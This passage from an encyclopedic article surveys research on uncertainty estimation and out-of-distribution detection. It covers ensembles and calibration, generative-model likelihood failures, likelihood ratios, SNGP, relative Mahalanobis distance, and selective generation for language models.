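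Wen and colleagues attribute AugMix's success with ensembles to the fact that it leaves labels unchanged. Label smoothing, which softens labels without blending images, harmed ensembles as Mixup did, which supports their explanation. But soft labels cannot be the only cause, because AugMix raised the ECE of deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 from 0.021 to 0.051. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) improved both accuracy and calibration by training each ensemble member with a different kind of augmentation, along with some unaltered images. Gillis and Trappenberg still listed calibration under shift as an open research direction in 2026.

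### Models of the data itself

A classifier estimates the probability of each label given an input, while a generative model estimates p(x), the probability (for continuous data, the density) of the input itself. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using a generative model to screen a classifier's inputs. If p(x) is low, the classifier was probably trained on little similar data and should not make a prediction. By 2018 generative models could produce realistic images, and many researchers expected them to be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

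Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea with Glow, a generative model that computes p(x) exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured probability in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more probable. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model assigned a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability it assigned a new CIFAR-10 image.

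The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) gave handwritten digits a higher probability than clothing. Averaging five models, which works for classifiers, changed almost nothing. The effect does not hold in reverse, however, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher probability than house numbers.

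The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed depends on how much the data vary. Suppose two datasets have the same mean, and the model's log-density curves downward around it. For a single pixel, the average log-density of the unfamiliar data exceeds that of the training data by approximately

½ h (σ²_new − σ²_train)

where h is the curvature, a negative number, and the σ² are the variances. If the model is a standard bell curve, h = −1. Training data with variance 1 and unfamiliar data with variance 0.25 give a difference of +0.375, in favour of the unfamiliar data. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar means, and house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. In the authors' phrase, one dataset "sits inside of" the other.

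The derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but it implies that making an image greyer should make it more probable, because its pixels move towards the middle of the range. The team observed this, and images of a single uniform colour scored highest of all.

### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the problem to the background. In their model of clothing pictures, log p(x) correlated at 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so they received high scores whatever their shape. In a model of bacterial DNA, the score depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a sequence is familiar.

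Their remedy treats each input as a background part and a meaningful part, and assumes that the two are independent, so that p(x) is the product of their probabilities. They trained a second model, p₀, on copies of the training data in which they had replaced a random share of the pixels or letters, usually 10 to 20%. The noise destroys the meaningful patterns but keeps the general statistics of the background. The new score is

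log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels, and the score shows how much better the first model explains the rest.

In a toy case with invented numbers, a familiar input has log p = −100 and an unfamiliar one has log p = −80, so p alone ranks the unfamiliar input as more probable. The background model gives them −130 and −85. Subtracting the background values gives scores of −100 + 130 = 30 for the familiar input and −80 + 85 = 5 for the unfamiliar one, which is the right order. Most of the unfamiliar input's high probability came from its background.

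The improvement on real data was large for images and modest for DNA:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, log p | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Later-discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The DNA test was new and closer to a practical problem than the image tests. Identifying bacteria from DNA in a patient's blood could speed up the diagnosis of infections, but by some estimates 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria. Ren and colleagues therefore split the data by date of discovery. They trained the model on ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, used 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 to adjust the method, and used 60 discovered later for the final test. Each input was a DNA fragment of 250 letters.

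An ensemble of 20 classifiers did worse than the likelihood ratio on this test, with an AUROC of 0.695. Measuring distance in a classifier's features had worked well on clothing and digits, but here its AUROC was 0.525, close to guessing. Bacteria that were genetically closer to the known classes were harder to detect. Ovadia and colleagues tested their methods on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria from the same benchmark. Even the best method, the ensemble, was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

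A practical weakness of the method is that someone has to choose the amount of noise. Ren and colleagues chose it using a second set of unfamiliar data, different from the one in the final test, though they reported that simulated data can also be used.

### Typicality and the limits of density

The most probable outcome can be one that almost never occurs. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but real sequences contain about 600 heads. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed another repair, which was to reject inputs with unusually high probability as well as those with unusually low probability. Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and raises an alarm if the result is too far from the average on the training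 data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary batches. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those in CIFAR-10, catching only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. For a model trained on faces, the probabilities of CIFAR images and of new faces overlapped almost perfectly, which Nalisnick and colleagues called a "fundamental limitation" because no test based on those probabilities can overcome it.

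A practical system usually has to judge one input at a time. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) designed DoSE for this in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. DoSE uses a generative model to compute several statistics of each input and flags inputs whose statistics are rare in the training data.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued that even a perfect density model may fail to detect anomalies, because density depends on how the data are described. Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. If the tiles are described by side length, they all have the same density. If they are described by area a, the density is 1/(2√a), which is 5 for a tile with a side of 0.1 metres and 0.5 for one with a side of 1 metre. The tiles are the same in both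 cases, and both descriptions are exact. Yet a rule that rejects low densities could accept both tiles under the first description and reject the large one under the second.

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because changing how the data are described multiplies p and p₀ by the same factor, which cancels. But the result depends on p₀, and choosing p₀ requires deciding beforehand which differences matter.

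Density estimation was still in use in 2026, though not always on raw inputs. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg give their highest rating for detecting unfamiliar inputs to a group of single-network methods that use a classifier's internal features. One of these, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (2023), estimates the density of those features rather than of the pixels. The survey concentrates on ensembles and Bayesian methods, so it is limited evidence about how the likelihood of raw inputs now compares. Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to any density model, however accurate, so a high likelihood alone still does not establish that an input is familiar.

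## Single networks, pretrained models and language models (2020 to 2026)

A Mondrian forest becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data, but ordinary neural networks do not. A classifier's last layer separates the classes with boundaries, and its confidence depends on how far an input lies from them. The classifier is therefore confident about a photograph far from every boundary, whether the photograph is a typical example of its class or looks like nothing in the training set. An ensemble has the same problem if all its members are confident in the same regions far from the training data. From 2020, Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors tried to make a single network's uncertainty grow with distance from the training data, which would also avoid having to train and run several networks.

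### Distance awareness in one network

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gave a fuller account of the method.

Liu and colleagues start from a worst case, in which a model must give probabilities for an input about which the training data offer no information, and an adversary chooses the true class. With two classes, a forecast of 90% and 10% can get a Brier score as bad as 1.62, while 50% and 50% always gets 0.5. The safest policy is therefore to use the model's normal prediction near the training data and equal probabilities far away. They acknowledge that this is pessimistic for related classes, since a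 classifier that has never seen a pickup truck does better to answer "truck" than to spread its probability evenly. Any version of the policy needs a measure of distance from the training data, which SNGP gets by making two changes to an ordinary network.

The first change is to the hidden layers, which turn an input x into a list of features h(x). Training lets these layers discard any difference that does not help to separate the known classes, so very different inputs can end up with nearly the same features. SNGP tries to keep the distance between features within two bounds:

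L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between the inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents the network from mapping different inputs to nearly the same features, and the upper bound prevents trivial changes to an input from changing its features much.

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. With α = 0.1 and ten blocks, the final distance is between 0.35 and 2.59 times the original. Spectral normalization enforces the limit by scaling down any weight matrix that can stretch an input by more than a set cap. The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because most networks compress their inputs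 and a very tight cap reduces accuracy.

The second change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. An exact one would be too slow, so SNGP uses 1,024 random cosine functions of the features and trains an ordinary linear layer on top of them. For each input this layer produces a logit, the score that the classifier converts into a probability, and a variance σ². Far from the training data, the logit approaches zero and the variance approaches its maximum. With two classes, the adjusted logit is

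logit / √(1 + πσ²/8)

A logit of 4 gives a probability of 98% if the variance is 0, but only about 79% if the variance is 20. In the second case, the division works like temperature scaling with a temperature of about 3, except that the temperature rises with distance from the data.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on requests to a chatbot. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort requests among 150 services, then added requests that belonged to none of them. The last column shows how well the model's confidence separated these added requests from the rest.

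| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of 10 plain networks | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.973 |

One SNGP network detected unsuitable requests about as well as an ensemble of ten plain networks, though the ensemble was more accurate. For image networks trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.799 to 0.846, but for detecting the more similar CIFAR-10 images only from 0.795 to 0.798. The new last layer without spectral normalization achieved most of these gains (0.835 and 0.797).

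Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) gave another reason for caution in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They tested how well the uncertainty from SNGP and five other single-pass methods separated wrong answers from right ones on distorted images. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.782 for a plain network, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.850 for an ensemble and 0.866 for Monte Carlo dropout. SNGP was the only single-pass method that improved on the plain network for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In simulated street scenes with changing light and rain, it did about as well as the plain network (0.853 against 0.854).

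The density-based method from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which had outperformed SNGP at detecting unfamiliar inputs, scored only 0.673 on the distorted CIFAR-10 images and, on the street scenes, 0.467, which is worse than guessing. A score can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs well but be poor at detecting wrong answers. Postels and colleagues also found no clear link between the strength of spectral normalization and the quality of the uncertainty. They suspect that the usual pixel-by-pixel distance between images means little. By that measure, a finely textured photograph shifted by a few pixels can be farther from the original than a plain grey square is.

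### Pretrained networks and similar classes

SNGP's small gain on CIFAR-10 pictures reflects a general difficulty with near-OOD inputs, whose classes resemble the familiar ones, as opposed to far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used pretraining to detect near-OOD inputs. They took a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, that had been pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on CIFAR-100. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures was 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. The team also scored about 0.96 when they tried a simplified version of the task themselves.

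This comparison mixes the effect of pretraining with the effects of a different network and detection method. Other results in the paper help separate these effects. Big Transfer, a network of an older design pretrained on the same collection, was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the basic Vision Transformer (91.6% against 91.0%) but had a lower AUROC (0.90 against 0.96). Pretraining without labels gave an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.93 for a version pretrained with labels that had about the same accuracy. ImageNet-21k contains many animals and vehicles, so the "unfamiliar" classes were new to the final classifier but not necessarily to the pretrained network.

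Fort and colleagues reported a rise from 0.66 to 0.77 on the bacterial DNA benchmark with a network pretrained on unlabelled DNA. Likelihood ratios had already reached 0.755 in 2019, which makes the gain look smaller.

The detector in these experiments was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features z lie from the centre μₖ of each class, relative to how much the features normally vary:

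MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within a class. With a single feature, the formula is the squared distance divided by the variance. The input's score is the smallest value over all classes, and a high score suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found a weakness in this sum. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, about 120 directions in feature space separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The many other directions did not, but together they contributed enough to the total to obscure the difference. The remedy resembles the likelihood ratio. It subtracts the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training data, regardless of class:

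RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

Suppose two classes have centres at −5 and 5 on one feature, each with variance 1, while a second feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. A familiar input at (5, 3) has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 + 9 = 9. An unfamiliar input at (2.5, 0), between the classes, has a distance of 6.25, so the plain score wrongly ranks the familiar input as more unusual. The variance of the first feature over all the data is 26, which makes the background distances about 9.96 for the familiar input and 0.24 for the unfamiliar one. Subtracting these cancels the second feature's contribution and leaves relative distances of about −1 for the familiar input and 6 for the unfamiliar one.

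The table gives AUROCs for the smallest distance and, in the last column, for ordinary confidence.

| Network | Familiar and unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| No pretraining | Known and new bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Pretrained only | Chatbot requests | 0.755 | 0.920 | not available |
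| Pretrained and fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | Chatbot requests | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | Known and new bacteria | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

The correction matters most when a network's features contain a lot of information irrelevant to the task. Fine-tuning appears to remove much of that information, and the correction's advantage then mostly disappears. DNA is the exception, but there the relative distance did no better than ordinary confidence.

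### Rare skin conditions

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) applied this research to photographs of skin conditions that doctors see in practice. The dataset included 199 rare conditions, some with only one example. The researchers kept the test set's rare conditions out of the training and validation sets, so a detector had to flag conditions it had never seen as unfamiliar.

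Earlier methods often put all known outliers into one "other" class. Roy and colleagues gave each rare training condition its own class and also trained the network to distinguish common conditions from rare ones. For example, if the network assigns probabilities of 40% to eczema and 25%, 20% and 15% to three rare conditions, eczema is the top answer. But the rare conditions total 60%, which is a reason to refer the patient to a specialist.

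This method detected unseen conditions better than existing ways of training on known outliers, and it helped with several kinds of pretrained network. The team also compared results across skin types and levels of medical risk. They scored mistakes by their approximate clinical consequences, because missing a dangerous condition is more serious than sending a healthy patient for a second look.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

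Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe using classifiers trained only on familiar data to detect unfamiliar data as "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are, and confidence scores measure how uncertain the classifier is between its labels, but neither measures whether the input comes from a new source.

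To demonstrate the problem, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two animals' features overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Confidence scores can make the opposite error as well, raising a false alarm on an ambiguous picture from a familiar class.

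Li and colleagues found similar limits in larger networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a simple detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that real detectors lack, and it still could not fully separate the harder datasets. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. The relative Mahalanobis distance has the same limitation because it uses only familiar data to estimate which directions to discount.

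The objection matters less if the detector is meant to catch wrong answers. An alarm on an ambiguous familiar picture then does little harm, because the answer may well be wrong. Confidently labelling a dog as a cat is a failure whatever the detector is for. SNGP's lower distance bound is designed to prevent such overlaps between features, but preserving pixel distances does not ensure that the features separate dogs from cats.

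Another response is to supply the missing information in words. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes. It separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.948, without any example images of the unfamiliar classes. The drawback is that someone has to anticipate what the unfamiliar classes might be.

Calibration under dataset shift also remains a problem for recent image models. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), corrections such as temperature scaling work well on familiar images and mild distortions. But they increased expected calibration error on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and on ImageNet-V2, a milder shift. After correction, the newer models were still better calibrated than older ones, even under severe shift.

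### When a language model should not answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each. The probability of the whole text is the product of these, which penalizes length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 20 tokens has a probability of 12%, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.003%. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the T tokens:

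perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Both texts then have a perplexity of 1.11. Lower values mean more predictable text, which may not be good text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC articles and then gave it CNN articles. A common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase unrelated to the news. Two equally good summaries can also have quite different probabilities if one uses a less common phrase.

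Ren, Luo and their co-authors, who included Lakshminarayanan, adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance to text:

1. Average the model's internal features over all the tokens of a document, to get one list of numbers for the input. Do the same for the summary.
2. Fit a bell curve to the features of the training documents, and another to those of their human-written summaries.
3. Fit background curves to a broad collection of web pages and to the summaries that the model itself writes for them.
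4. Subtract the background distance from the training distance. A positive score means that the text looks more like the general web than like the training data.

The method needs no second language model and adds very little computation. The table shows how well three scores separated other documents from BBC articles, measured by AUROC.

| Unfamiliar documents | Perplexity | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, summary |
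|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model's summaries of them had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The distance scores also worked on most translation tests, but every method failed on legal texts, with AUROCs no higher than about 0.51, possibly because those texts shared many words with the training data.

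A model trained on the BBC may summarize many CNN articles well, so refusing every unfamiliar document would discard good summaries. Selective generation instead ranks outputs by expected quality, keeps the best and abstains on the rest. A news service might publish the top 70% of summaries automatically and send the others to an editor. Perplexity predicted quality reasonably well on familiar documents, but combining it with the distance score worked much better on unfamiliar ones.

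A simple classifier trained to separate the two kinds of text detected CNN and Daily Mail articles even better than the relative distance did, with an AUROC of 0.997 on the inputs. But it gave news from other publishers about the same scores as casual dialogues. The relative distance placed other news between the two extremes, which makes it more useful for deciding how far to trust a summary.

In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023), Lakshminarayanan and four co-authors then examined how language models evaluate their own output. In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe uncertainty in large language models as an emerging area.

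### Uncertainty as a basis for reliability

In the seminar talk *Building neural networks that know what they don't know*, Lakshminarayanan (2022) described good uncertainty estimates as "important to know when to trust a model's predictions". He stressed deploying models safely when the data they are used on may differ from their training data. He presented SNGP and ensembles as complementary.

*Plex*, a 2022 paper by Dustin Tran, Lakshminarayanan and 24 others, sets out a broader view. Its abstract, which Google Research reproduces, defines a reliable model as one that predicts well and also performs consistently on three kinds of task:

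- **Uncertainty**, such as abstaining when an answer is likely to be wrong or recognizing an unknown class.
- **Robust generalization**, which means accurate predictions and good probabilities on both familiar and shifted data.
- **Adaptation**, such as learning from a few examples or choosing which new examples people should label.

The third part depends on the first, because a model can use its uncertainty to select the examples it would learn most from. The team extended one pretrained image model and one pretrained language model, and evaluated them on 11 types of task across 36 datasets. They reported large improvements over earlier methods without designing a separate model for each task. Larger models and more pretraining data brought further gains.

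*Introspective Self-play* (2023) addressed a case where this selection can fail. Misleading patterns in the training data can make uncertainty estimates worse, so a model may miss examples from underrepresented groups. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors added a training task in which the model also predicts how biased the data are around each example. On two real-world tasks, this helped the model find more examples from those groups.

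Lakshminarayanan also helped create Uncertainty Baselines, an open-source collection of 19 methods on 9 tasks that researchers can use as common code for comparisons. He co-organized several workshops on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning, and gave a tutorial on the subject with Tran and Jasper Snoek at NeurIPS 2020.

Several of his papers connect this research to AI safety by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues about accidents in machine-learning systems. Liu and colleagues cite it on the danger that confident but wrong decisions could lead to ethical violations, misleading scientific conclusions or fatal accidents. Fort and colleagues cite it on the need for models to be robust to changes in the data as well as accurate. The paper on relative Mahalanobis distance cites it on the importance of detecting unfamiliar inputs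 wherever mistakes could endanger people.
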